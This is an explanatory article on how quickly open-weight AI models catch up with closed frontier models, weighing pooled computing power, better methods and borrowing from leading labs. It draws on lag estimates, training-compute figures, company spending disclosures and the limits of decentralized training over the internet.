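# Do open AI models catch up through pooled computing power or better algorithms?

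## What are the rival explanations for fast open-source progress?

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can download and run. Open developers, which include companies, research institutes and volunteer groups, release such models. Their models trail those of the leading labs, the few companies whose closed models score highest at a given date. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months, measured from when a closed model reaches a score to when an open-weight model does. Open developers have usually had far less computing power than the leading labs. Observers disagree about whether open developers make up for this with hardware pooled from many contributors, with better methods, or with help from the leading labs' own models.

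The dispute reached a wide public on 4 May 2023, when the newsletter SemiAnalysis published a leaked memo by an unnamed Google researcher, with a short preface, as *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"* (Patel and Ahmad, 2023). The researcher thought that neither Google nor OpenAI had a moat, which is business slang for an advantage that competitors cannot easily overcome.

The memo's case rests on about six weeks of events. Meta announced its language model LLaMA on 24 February 2023, publishing the code but holding back the weights (another word for the parameters). The weights leaked within a week or so. LLaMA could continue a text, but nobody had trained it to follow instructions or hold a conversation. On 13 March a Stanford group released Alpaca, a version that did follow instructions, and a programmer, Eric Wang, showed how to do that training within hours on a single gaming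 graphics card. Five days later LLaMA ran on a MacBook's ordinary processor. On 19 March a group from several universities released Vicuna, a chatbot that cost $300 to train. Two more projects, GPT4All and Koala, soon followed and cost $100 each. The researcher wrote that outsiders were doing things with $100 and 13 billion parameters that Google struggled to do with $10 million and 540 billion.

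The researcher gave much of the credit to low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, a low-cost form of fine-tuning. Fine-tuning means training a model further, after its main training, on a small set of new examples. A model stores its parameters in large tables of numbers, or matrices, and ordinary fine-tuning changes all of them. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, froze the original matrices instead. For each matrix they wanted to adapt, they trained two thin matrices whose product has the same shape, and added that product to the original. In GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model, an attention matrix measures 12,288 by 12,288 and holds about 151 million numbers. Two thin matrices with a width of four hold about 98,000 in total. The file that stores the adaptation for all of GPT-3 shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

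The other savings were smaller. Training needed about a third as much memory and ran about 25% faster. LoRA made it easy to alter a large model on modest hardware, but someone still had to pay to train the large model.

The researcher concluded from LoRA that small models would overtake large ones, even if they started out worse, because their improvements accumulate and almost anyone could add one within a day. One contributor can add instruction-following, another can add dialogue or tool use, and many small updates together can change a model as thoroughly as full retraining. A company that trains a giant model from scratch loses those improvements. The researcher also argued that secrecy would not protect the large labs, because their researchers kept leaving for competitors and outside institutions were trying a wider range of ideas than Google could. "We have no secret sauce," the researcher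 wrote, adding that few customers would pay for a restricted model if a free one was about as good.

Patel and Ahmad added that the memo was one employee's opinion, and that neither they nor the other researchers they asked agreed with it. Some of the memo's evidence was weak. *Leaked Google document* (Willison, 2023), an admiring commentary from the same day, reports the figures from its chart. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, graded the answers of several chatbots on a scale that set ChatGPT at 100%. Vicuna got 92% and Google's Bard 93%, but the raw 13-billion-parameter LLaMA already got 68%. On this scale, the outsiders had added 24 points to a base model that Meta had paid for. The Google researcher also admitted that the grading method was suspect.

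Three years later, Patel returned to the subject with Cloutier, Kan and colleagues. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) compared models from each period on benchmarks suited to that period. Llama 2, which Meta released two months after the memo, had a combined score of 39.9, against 75.7 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model then used in ChatGPT. Open developers did not close that gap until July 2024, with Llama 3.1, a 405-billion-parameter model also from Meta, one of the richest companies in the world. So the claim that the best small models were already "largely indistinguishable from ChatGPT" was more than a year early, though the researcher was right that the gap would close. According to Cloutier and colleagues, a leading lab jumps ahead, the others work out what it did and reproduce it, and each round of catching up takes less time than the one before.

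### What "open" means, and who the open developers are

The hobbyists and university groups described in the memo are not representative of who builds the strongest open-weight models now. The word "open" causes some of the confusion. In the lecture *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026), who helped build the OLMo models, reserves "open source" for models released with their training data and code as well as their weights, so that others can repeat the work. These models, also called fully open, include OLMo and Pythia, a family of models that the research group EleutherAI built to study scaling. Llama, DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi are open-weight only. Some models fall in between, such as Nvidia's Nemotron models, for which the company releases much of the training data but not all.

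Full openness is rare among prominent models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable releases and found that none came with the description of training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. This matters here because an outsider who has only the weights cannot see what data went into a model or how much computation its developer spent on failed attempts.

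How much of a model is released does not indicate who built it. Lambert describes BLOOM, a fully open model from 2022, as a community-driven project, and it comes closest to what many people imagine when they hear "open-source AI". But fully open models don't always come from volunteers. Mozilla also describes a Swiss public consortium that trained one on public supercomputers and released everything. An open-weight model may come from a company that differs from a leading lab mainly in releasing the finished weights.

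By 2026 most of the strongest open models came from China. In February, Lambert (2026) observed in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* that the open-weight models people talked about had all come from China for a year, whereas earlier they had almost always been Meta's Llamas. In December, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, ranked Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, first among open-weight models and Amazon's Ergo highest among those from the United States. The Chinese developers are well funded. Moonshot raised $3.5 billion in July 2026 at a valuation of $35 billion, according to *China's Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation* (2026), whose headline figure is in Singapore dollars. A month earlier, Dina (2026), in *Moonshot AI seeks $30bn valuation, 7x jump in six months*, put the value of Zhipu, which develops the GLM models,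 at $80 billion.

### Training compute and effective compute

Developers measure the computation used to develop a model in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication. Training compute is the total for the final run or runs that produce a released model. Experiment compute is the total for trials before and around those runs. Most compute spending at AI labs goes to experiments, including at the Chinese open developers MiniMax and Zhipu, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

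Training has two main stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing, which gives it most of its general knowledge. Post-training then makes the model useful. This stage includes imitation of good example answers and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a program or a second model scores the attempts, and training shifts the parameters towards whatever scored well. Kimi K3.1 Pro shows how much post-training alone can improve a model. Moonshot built it on the same base as its predecessor, the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3, and Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that the main change was much more reinforcement learning. Apart from a few that their developers trained from scratch, the cheap models of 2023 were also made by post-training an existing model. Alpaca and Vicuna, for example, were built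 on models that Meta had pretrained.

To compare a developer that has more hardware with one that has better methods, researchers need a common unit. They use effective compute, which Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains as follows. Draw a line that relates training compute to capability for some standard method. A better method shifts the line, so that the same capability now takes fewer FLOP. The factor saved is the method's compute-equivalent gain: a method that reaches the old score with a third of the FLOP has a gain of 3. Multiply the gains of everything a developer does better than the standard and the result is the efficiency of its methods, A. With C for training compute, effective compute is

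E = A × C

and two developers with the same E should get models of about the same capability.

DeepSeek's R1, an open-weight model released in January 2025, came close to OpenAI's o1 on some benchmarks. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and its speculative guess for o1 is 4 × 10²⁵. In units of 10²⁴ FLOP, compute (C) is therefore 4 for DeepSeek and 40 for OpenAI. If OpenAI's efficiency (A) is set at 1, its E = A × C is 40. DeepSeek would need A = 10 to match that. With A = 4, it would reach only 16, less than half of OpenAI's total.

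In this formula, A covers data as well as algorithms. Epoch AI suspects that better data accounts for most of the measured gains, which makes the common phrase "algorithmic progress" somewhat misleading. A can also vary with scale, because some methods are scale-dependent improvements, whose compute-equivalent gain grows with the size of the training run. These methods are most useful to developers with the most hardware.

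### The explanations

The R1 example leaves a factor of ten to explain. The compute explanation is that open developers have more compute than they appear to, and people mean at least three different things by this.

One explanation is pooled hardware, where many separate owners connect their machines over the internet to train a single model. The training compute, C, is the sum of what they contribute minus what slow connections waste. If this is how open developers keep up, they should have done the final training runs of their best models on machines belonging to many owners.

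Another possible explanation is the total number of experiments that contributors run. Each contributor works alone on something small and publishes what worked. No single run is large, but all the trials together may exceed what any one lab could run, and everybody can use the results. This is close to what the Google researcher had in mind. It is an unusual compute explanation because the computation used in the trials isn't counted in C for the final model. The trials produce knowledge, which raises A.

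In the third and simplest reading, one organisation owns or rents a large cluster of chips, trains its model there as a leading lab would, and then gives away the weights. A White House official was talking about compute in this sense when he or she accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on restricted Nvidia chips. Evidence for one reading doesn't support the others. For example, Moonshot's billions make it more likely that some open developers have large clusters, but have no bearing on whether volunteers could match one.

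The algorithm explanation attributes the factor of ten to A, and it has two versions. In one, open developers invent better methods that the leading labs do not have. In the other, they copy methods, either by taking them from published papers or people who have changed jobs, or by working out how a closed model must function once its release has shown what is possible. The difference matters for forecasts because, as Epoch AI points out, only invention gives a developer with little compute a chance of overtaking the leaders, while copying mostly helps it follow them.

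Matching a closed model some months late is also easier than it looks, because the open developer only has to reach the effective compute that the leading lab had back then. Methods have improved for everyone since, so the same score now takes fewer FLOP. The open developer can therefore match the old model with less compute than the original took, even if its methods are no better than the leading lab's are today.

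Neither version explains a narrow gap unless it also meets a condition that Epoch AI spells out: the gain in efficiency must favour the developer with less compute. The effective compute of an open developer, as a share of a leading lab's, is

E(open) / E(leading) = [A(open) / A(leading)] × [C(open) / C(leading)]

Open developers publish much of what they find, so the leading labs can use it too. If open developers have a tenth of the leading labs' compute and both adopt a method that doubles efficiency, the gap in effective compute stays tenfold. A list of inventions by open developers is therefore weak evidence that they catch up through better algorithms, unless the leading labs lacked those methods or gained less from them.

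A third possible explanation, besides compute and algorithms, is borrowing. An open developer can start from something another company's computation has already produced, either model weights, as with LLaMA in 2023, or text written by a leading lab's model, which the developer uses as training data (distillation). Borrowing requires neither a large cluster nor a new idea, but it does require someone ahead to borrow from. Copying another developer's methods also requires someone ahead, but a borrower takes the product rather than the method.

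These explanations compete, but more than one can be true. E is the product of compute and efficiency, so DeepSeek could have made up its factor of ten with, for example, twice the compute that Epoch AI estimated and five times the efficiency. The causes also affect each other. Researchers need compute for experiments to find better methods and to check that copied ones work. Better methods can also make compute more useful, as LoRA did for people with very small amounts of it. LoRA came from Microsoft, so the outsiders who used it in 2023 were copying a large company's published work.

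Nobody can observe A directly, which makes the explanations even harder to tell apart. Researchers estimate a model's capability and the FLOP used in its final training, then attribute to efficiency whatever the FLOP can't explain. If a developer understates its training compute, the estimate of A rises. It also rises if an open developer trains on the answers of a leading lab's model, because the compute the lab used for that model isn't counted. The estimates therefore may not distinguish a developer that invented more efficient methods from one that borrowed heavily from another lab.

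Several explanations can apply to a single model, as they do to Vicuna, the $300 chatbot. Meta had already pretrained the underlying model on its own hardware, and the $300 covered only the last step of training. That step borrowed from a leading lab, because the training examples were conversations with ChatGPT that users had posted on a public website. Vicuna's makers could also draw on other outsiders' experiments, including Alpaca, which was then six days old.

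## How far behind are open models, and how much less compute do they use?

There are two ways to measure how far open models lag behind closed ones. The backward-looking lag is the time since closed models first reached the level of today's best open-weight model. The forward-looking lag is the time open developers will need to reach the level of today's best closed model. Scores and release dates are enough to calculate the backward-looking lag, but the forward-looking lag is a forecast until an open developer reaches that level.

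In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the newsletter writer scaling01 (2026) calculated both lags for Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced on 16 July 2026. Kimi K3 had a preliminary score of 155.5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI compiles from the results of many benchmarks. That score falls between those of two OpenAI models, GPT-5.3 Codex from February and GPT-5.4 Pro from March, so the backward-looking lag is 4.4 to 5.3 months. For the forward-looking lag, scaling01 used Anthropic's Mythos Preview, announced on 7 April, and estimated its ECI at 161. The trend line for Chinese models reaches 161 in March 2027, eleven months after that announcement, with a 90% band of 8.7 to 14.4 months.

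The wait may be shorter than that. According to scaling01, Anthropic's later model Claude Fable 5 is about level with Mythos Preview. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, seven months after Mythos Preview, and scores from Raschka, on a different index, show it was already ahead of Fable 5 by then.

### Estimates of the lag

Nearly all published estimates measure past lags. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the lag since January 2023 had averaged three months, or about 7 ECI points. The four-month average for early 2026 corresponds to 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. The rise from three months to four is weak evidence that open developers are falling further behind, because the older figure averages almost three years and the newer one only five months.

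To get the 2026 figure, Epoch AI took the open-weight model with the highest ECI on each day of the period and looked for the last date on which the best closed model was not clearly better. Because ECI scores are uncertain, Epoch AI recalculated them many times from random resamples of the benchmark results. It treated an open-weight model as having caught up with a closed model if the open-weight model scored higher in at least 5% of the resamples.

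This rule is generous. If the open-weight model's best-estimate score has to be higher, the average lag becomes six months. That also fits better with an 8-point gap, because OpenAI's models gain about 14 points a year on scaling01's trend line and would need nearly seven months to gain 8.

Scores also rise in jumps as new models come out, so any single figure for the lag is imprecise. Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when Moonshot released it on 20 April 2026, which put it between GPT-5 (150.0 the previous August) and Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5 in November). The lag is more than eight months measured from GPT-5, but five months measured from Gemini 3 Pro.

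Raschka used the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, a scale built for comparing models over time. For each open-weight model, he counted the days from the release of the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as well to the day the open model's weights became public. At release, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 130 days, Kimi K3 95 days, Kimi K3.1 Pro 64 days and Amazon Ergo 175 days. The lag then grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model. By 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind.

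The estimated lag depends heavily on the choice of index. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a third scale, Kimi K3 scored above Claude Opus 4.8 and below Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had released 49 and 37 days earlier, respectively. That is a lag of 1.2 to 1.6 months, compared with 4.4 to 5.3 months on ECI. According to scaling01, tasks for AI agents and short coding problems make up 58% of the Intelligence Index, and Kimi K3 is strong at these. It was much weaker on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, where it trailed GPT-5.2 Pro, then seven months old. ECI estimates each benchmark's difficulty and how well it separates models of similar ability from the results themselves, so it depends less on hand-chosen weights.

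Open models tend to lag further behind on particular skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that Zhipu's GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model at hacking tasks in October 2026, matched the level closed models had reached 6 to 7 months earlier. The lag was about 7 months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found something similar for hacking in mid-2026. On 70 short tasks in its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On a simulated attack on a company network, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI had found lags of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models from January to September 2025, so the gap had narrowed on its tests.

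### Why most of the figures are probably too low

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) showed how much better a developer's choice of benchmarks can make its model look. DeepSeek released V4 Pro in April 2026, and its own results made the model look about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. CAISI (2026) chose nine benchmarks before seeing any results, and found V4 Pro level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

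On well-known public tests, V4 Pro nearly matched or beat Opus 4.6. It scored 90% to Opus 4.6's 91% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 97% to 92% on one mathematics contest. It did far worse than Opus 4.6 on tests it was less likely to have been trained for. On PortBench, an unpublished test in which models translate software from one programming language to another, V4 Pro scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. On ARC-AGI-2, a partly private set of abstract puzzles, V4 Pro scored 46% and Opus 4.6 scored 63%.

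CAISI also combined all the results into one scale, on which a 200-point lead means three times the odds of solving a given task. V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's newest model, scored 1,260. Compared with V4 Pro, Opus 4.6 therefore had about three times the odds of solving a given task, and GPT-5.5 had about twelve times the odds. CAISI gave five subject areas equal weight, and V4 Pro would have looked better if mathematics had counted for more and hacking for less.

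Other models also lag further on private tests than on public ones. In spring 2026, open-weight models were roughly 4 to 6 months behind on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. Those ranges come from 17 benchmarks, eight of them private, and about 110 cases in which an open-weight model passed a score that a closed model had passed first.

Epoch AI's estimate of four months is probably too short, and so is Raschka's 93 days if his index relies on public tests, because scores on public benchmarks can overstate how good open models are. Developers can train on the public questions, deliberately or by failing to remove them from the training data. They can also use reinforcement learning on practice tasks that closely resemble a benchmark. All developers can do this, but Epoch AI thinks open developers do it more aggressively. Cloutier and colleagues found that Kimi K3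 beat Fable 5 on their selection of benchmarks, yet they still preferred Fable 5 for their own daily work. They attributed this partly to Anthropic's better software around the model and largely to the limits of benchmarks.

Private tests can make the lag look longer than it is. Evaluators who want to keep their questions secret often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies instead of the developer's own service, and a faulty setup there can lower the scores. This probably doesn't explain the eight-month lag that CAISI found, because CAISI ran V4 Pro on rented chips with DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced DeepSeek's published GPQA-Diamond result. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models it tested, and thinks its setup slightly understated their performance.

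Delays in releasing closed models also shorten the measured lag, which starts only at release. Anthropic's employees had access to Mythos Preview by 24 February 2026, six weeks before the announcement. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it, according to Cloutier and colleagues. Open developers also take time to publish a finished model, so the measured lag is too short only by the difference between the two delays. If the leading labs wait three months longer than open developers do, a measured lag of four months means a real lag of seven.

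### How new training approaches reopen the gap

Cloutier and colleagues describe a cycle in which open models fall behind and then catch up, which an average lag hides. They used separate benchmarks for each of three eras, because developers soon master any fixed set of tests. In the early era, developers focused on scaling up pretraining. In the reasoning era, they trained models to work through a problem before answering. In the current era, they train models as agents that write software, search the web and operate computers.

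OpenAI started the reasoning era on 12 September 2024 with o1-preview. DeepSeek-R1 followed four months later and was 12.1 points behind on that era's benchmarks, whereas Llama 2 had been 35.8 points behind at the same stage of the scaling era. An updated R1 closed the gap in May 2025, 8.5 months after o1-preview. In the agent era, which Cloutier and colleagues date from the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, Kimi K2.6 passed that model after 4.8 months. They conclude that the time open models take to close the gap halves with each era.

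Three eras are very few from which to infer a trend, and the result depends on which model is chosen to start each era. GPT-5.2 came out within weeks of Opus 4.5 and scored higher on the same agent benchmarks. Open developers took six months to pass it, so if GPT-5.2 started the era instead, the lag would have fallen from 8.5 months to 6, which is far from a halving. The method also measures the lag only until an open-weight model passes the first model of an era, and the leading labs have usually released better models by then.

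In the earliest era, too, the measured lag depends heavily on the benchmarks. Raschka counts 71 days from OpenAI's release of GPT-4o to the release of Llama 3.1 405B. In tests by Cloutier and colleagues, no open-weight model matched GPT-4o until DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024, more than seven months after GPT-4o's release.

Other measurements don't show the lag steadily narrowing, so its direction is less well established than its size. On both private and public benchmarks, the lag was shortest around the release of R1 in January 2025 and then grew. AISI found that the gap in hacking ability had shrunk, but warned that its result did not include any open-weight model released in response to the jumps in ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April 2026. Kimi K3, the next candidate, fell well short. In joint tests with AISI, CAISI found that it completed an average of 17 of the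 32 steps in a simulated network attack, while the most capable US models completed 28.5.

### Training compute

Epoch AI labels each of its training compute estimates with a confidence level. The table gives the estimates for several prominent models, with their ECI scores where Epoch has published them.

| Model | Release | Weights | Training compute (FLOP) | Confidence | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
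| GPT-4 | March 2023 | closed | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | likely | 126.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | closed | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | likely | 142.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1, updated | May 2025 | open | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | confident | 142.2 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | closed | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | speculative | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | closed | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | speculative | 150.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | open | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | likely | 146.5 |
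| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | open | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | likely | 148.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | open | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | likely | none |

The open-weight models in the table used between a third and a hundredth of the compute of the closed models from 2025. Even V4 Pro used less than half as much as GPT-4, which OpenAI had released three years earlier. DeepSeek's training compute has also grown slowly. It roughly tripled from V3 in December 2024 to V4 Pro, a little more than doubling each year, while Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

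Open developers have not always used less compute than closed ones. Meta used 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, nearly twice what GPT-4 took. Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet a month earlier, and Epoch AI estimates that it took 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Claude still scored slightly higher on the October 2025 version of the ECI, at 130.0 against 128.1 for Llama. The high efficiency of recent open-weight models is specific to certain developers, mostly Chinese ones, and doesn't come automatically with publishing the weights.

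The gap is harder to measure for the newest models. Epoch AI's May 2026 data has no training-compute figure for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. For Kimi K3, a rough calculation is possible. A model reads its training text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and training takes about six FLOP per token for every parameter in use. According to the model card in Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the model uses only 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters for any one token. If Moonshot trained it on 30 trillion tokens, which is an assumption, then

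6 × (1.04 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹³) ≈ 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That is about three times as much as Kimi K2.5 and close to GPT-4. Training on half as many tokens would halve the figure, and reinforcement learning would add to it. Outside guesses for the largest closed models of 2026 are a little over 10²⁷ FLOP, which would leave a gap of at least fifty times, but these guesses rest on very little evidence.

### What the companies spend

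Besides final runs and experiments, research compute goes into generating training data and into models that a company never releases. Few companies publish the total. MiniMax and Zhipu had to disclose theirs when they went public in January 2026, which allowed a comparison with OpenAI. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates how much of the disclosed totals went to final runs. It converts the FLOP for each released model into hours of chip time and multiplies by a rental price of $1.50 to $3 an hour.

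| Company | Period | Research compute | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | about $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Zhipu | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

OpenAI spent about $480 million on final training runs, 15 times as much as MiniMax ($32 million) and 18 times as much as Zhipu ($27 million). On everything other than final runs, it spent about 41 times as much as MiniMax and 24 times as much as Zhipu. The compute gap is wider in experiments than in final training, so comparing only the training FLOP of released models understates the leading labs' advantage.

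A developer that follows others should need fewer experiments, because it can see which ideas worked. MiniMax's larger share for final runs fits this, but Zhipu's share doesn't. Even the MiniMax figure is uncertain, because about 40% of the training compute went to one video model, Hailuo 02, whose cost Denain and Wu could only narrow to between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share for final runs falls to about 12%. The Zhipu total covers only compute bought from outside providers, not the company's own machines. Spending is also an imperfect measure of FLOP, because chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run.

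The gap was similar for Anthropic in 2025. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that the company's expenses totaled $9.7 billion, including $4.1 billion for training models. It also estimates that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute that year as MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

The leading labs' total capacity is larger still, because they also run their models for customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025, OpenAI used computing capacity equivalent to about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI lab 1.0 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. These are middle estimates with wide margins, and Google DeepMind's range is 1.0 to 2.5 million. OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and serving customers in 2025. It has committed to spend roughly $50 billion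 on compute in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025.

A final run like Kimi K2.5's, at 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would take about 6.5 million hours on a single H100 if the chip works at a quarter of its peak speed, the middle of the range that Denain and Wu assume for pretraining. At the rental prices they use, that would cost $10 million to $20 million. On these numbers, all of OpenAI's chips together could do the same arithmetic in under four hours, although no company could organise a training run that way.

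MiniMax and Zhipu may not be typical of open developers. DeepSeek and Moonshot have published no comparable accounts, and the $3.5 billion that Moonshot raised in July 2026 is many times what MiniMax or Zhipu spent on research compute in the periods they disclosed. According to Epoch AI, the five leading labs together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and OpenAI used 10% to 15%.

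### What a matched pair leaves unexplained

Comparing two models with nearly the same score gives a direct estimate of the open developer's efficiency gain. GPT-5 scored 150.0 in August 2025 with about 66 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 less than six months later with about 5.8 × 10²⁴. OpenAI used 11.4 times as much compute.

Some of that factor needs no special explanation, because methods improved for everyone in the meantime. Suppose that shared methods cut the compute needed for a given score threefold each year. Estimates of this rate vary widely, so three is only an assumption, but it isn't far from Moonshot's own experience. In the launch announcement, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the company credits new architecture, training and data with making Kimi K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as Kimi K2, which it had released a year earlier. The 173 days between GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 are 0.47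 of a year, so

3^0.47 ≈ 1.7 and 11.4 ÷ 1.7 ≈ 6.8

The passage of time accounts for a factor of 1.7. The remaining factor of roughly 7 could come from better methods, borrowing from the leading labs, or errors in the estimates.

The remainder is very sensitive to the inputs. Epoch AI labels its compute estimate for GPT-5 speculative. If the true figure were a third as large, the remainder would fall to about 2, and if it were three times as large, the remainder would rise to 20. The assumed rate of progress matters less because the two models are so close in time.

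The comparison also needs a correction for the difference in scores. Kimi K2.5 scored 1.8 points below GPT-5, and OpenAI's models, which improve by 14 points a year, gain that much in about six weeks. If training compute grows fivefold a year and methods improve threefold, the leading labs' effective compute grows about 15-fold a year, or 1.4-fold in six weeks. Dividing by 1.4 reduces the remainder to 4.8.

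Tuning to public tests could account for much of the remainder. If Kimi K2.5 was really four months further behind than its ECI implies, which is the typical difference between private and public benchmarks, the remainder shrinks by another factor of 2.5, to about 2.

| Change to the calculation | Factor left to explain |
|---|---|
| None | 6.8 |
| Shared methods improve 2-fold a year | 8.2 |
| Shared methods improve 10-fold a year | 3.8 |
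| GPT-5 used a third of the estimated compute | 2.3 |
| GPT-5 used three times the estimated compute | 20 |
| Correct for the 1.8-point difference in ECI | 4.8 |
| Correct for that and for four months of tuning to public tests | 2.0 |

Combining both score corrections with the low figure for GPT-5's compute brings the result below 1, which means Moonshot would have needed no efficiency advantage.

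Compute estimates are firmer for a second pair of models, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The updated DeepSeek-R1 scored 142.2 in May 2025, three months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 142.0. Anthropic used about 8 times as much compute as DeepSeek. Three months of shared progress explains a factor of 1.3, which leaves a factor of about 6. Applying the same four-month allowance for tuning to public tests lowers it to 2.5. A range of 2.5 to 6 is therefore more credible than any estimate that depends on GPT-5. Comparing Kimi K2.5 with Grok 4, which scored slightly lower, would leave a factor of about 47, but Epoch AI considers Grok 4 inefficient for its size, so most of that factor probably reflects inefficient training at xAI.

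On 5 August 2025, OpenAI released an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, which Epoch AI estimates took 4.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Alibaba had released a version of Qwen3-235B, with an estimated 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, eleven days earlier, so the two can be compared without adjusting for time. Alibaba's model scored 145.8 and OpenAI's scored 140.8. At the same exchange rate between points and compute, that lead is equivalent to using about 2.6 times as much compute, although the margins of error on the two scores overlap. OpenAI may have kept its best methods out of a model it was giving away, and Alibaba may have tuned its model more to the benchmarks.

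## Can volunteers and small groups pool enough compute over the internet?

Volunteers can pool enormous computing power for some scientific problems. In April 2020, more than 700,000 people lent their computers to Folding@home, which simulates how proteins move, and together supplied 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. Diskin, Bukhtiyarov and colleagues (2021) explain in *Distributed Deep Learning In Open Collaborations* why training a model is harder to share. Computers that train a single model have to keep exchanging results over slow home connections while participants join and leave. Volunteers for a project called MLC@Home didn't need to communicate because they trained many small, separate models.

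### Why training needs constant communication

In the simplest form of shared training, called data parallelism, every machine holds a complete copy of the model. Each machine processes its own share of a batch of text and computes a gradient, a list with one number for each parameter that indicates how to change it to predict that text better. The machines then average their gradients and all make the same update, which keeps the copies identical, before moving on to the next batch.

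The example in Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) is a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters. A typical home connection uploads about 60 million bits per second. If each machine sends and receives one 32-bit number per parameter, a single update takes

2 × (6.71 × 10¹¹) × 32 ÷ (6 × 10⁷) ≈ 720,000 seconds, or about 8 days

DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens in batches of 63 million, which makes about 235,000 updates. Exchanging the gradients for all of them would take about 5,000 years. In ten minutes, machines on the same connection could synchronise a model of at most about 600 million parameters, less than a thousandth the size of DeepSeek-V3.

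Unreliable machines are another problem, because in ordinary training one failed machine holds up all the others. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agora* that Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3.1 405B, even though it controlled the whole cluster. Meta could restart from a saved copy each time, but a network of volunteers who come and go every few minutes would spend most of its time restarting.

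### How developers reduce the traffic

The most important remedy is to synchronise less often. In DiLoCo, a method from Google DeepMind, each participant trains its own copy of the model for many steps and then shares only the total change. In tests, sharing every 500 steps instead of after every step cut the traffic 500-fold and made the model only slightly worse.

The loss grows with the number of nodes, meaning participants' machines or groups of machines. Going from one node to eight does as much harm as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase costs another factor of 1.5, then 10,000 nodes, which is about 8^4.4, carry a penalty of

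1.5^4.4 ≈ 6

Such a network would need six times the FLOP of a central cluster to train an equally good model. That figure is a simple extrapolation, and no DiLoCo run has come close to 10,000 nodes.

Participants can also compress what they send. They can store each number in 8 or 4 bits instead of 32, or send only the largest changes. Each participant keeps track of what it left out and adds that to its next update, so small changes eventually get through. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, combined these techniques to train a 72-billion-parameter model. They divided most of the parameters into blocks of 4,096 and sent only the 64 largest changes from each block, with 2 bits for the size of a change and 12 for its position. A block then takes

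64 × (2 + 12) = 896 bits

instead of 131,072, a 146-fold saving. Participants exchanged updates only once every 30 steps, so each uploaded about 4,400 times less data than in ordinary training. The same reduction in all traffic would cut the 5,000 years in the DeepSeek-V3 example to about 14 months.

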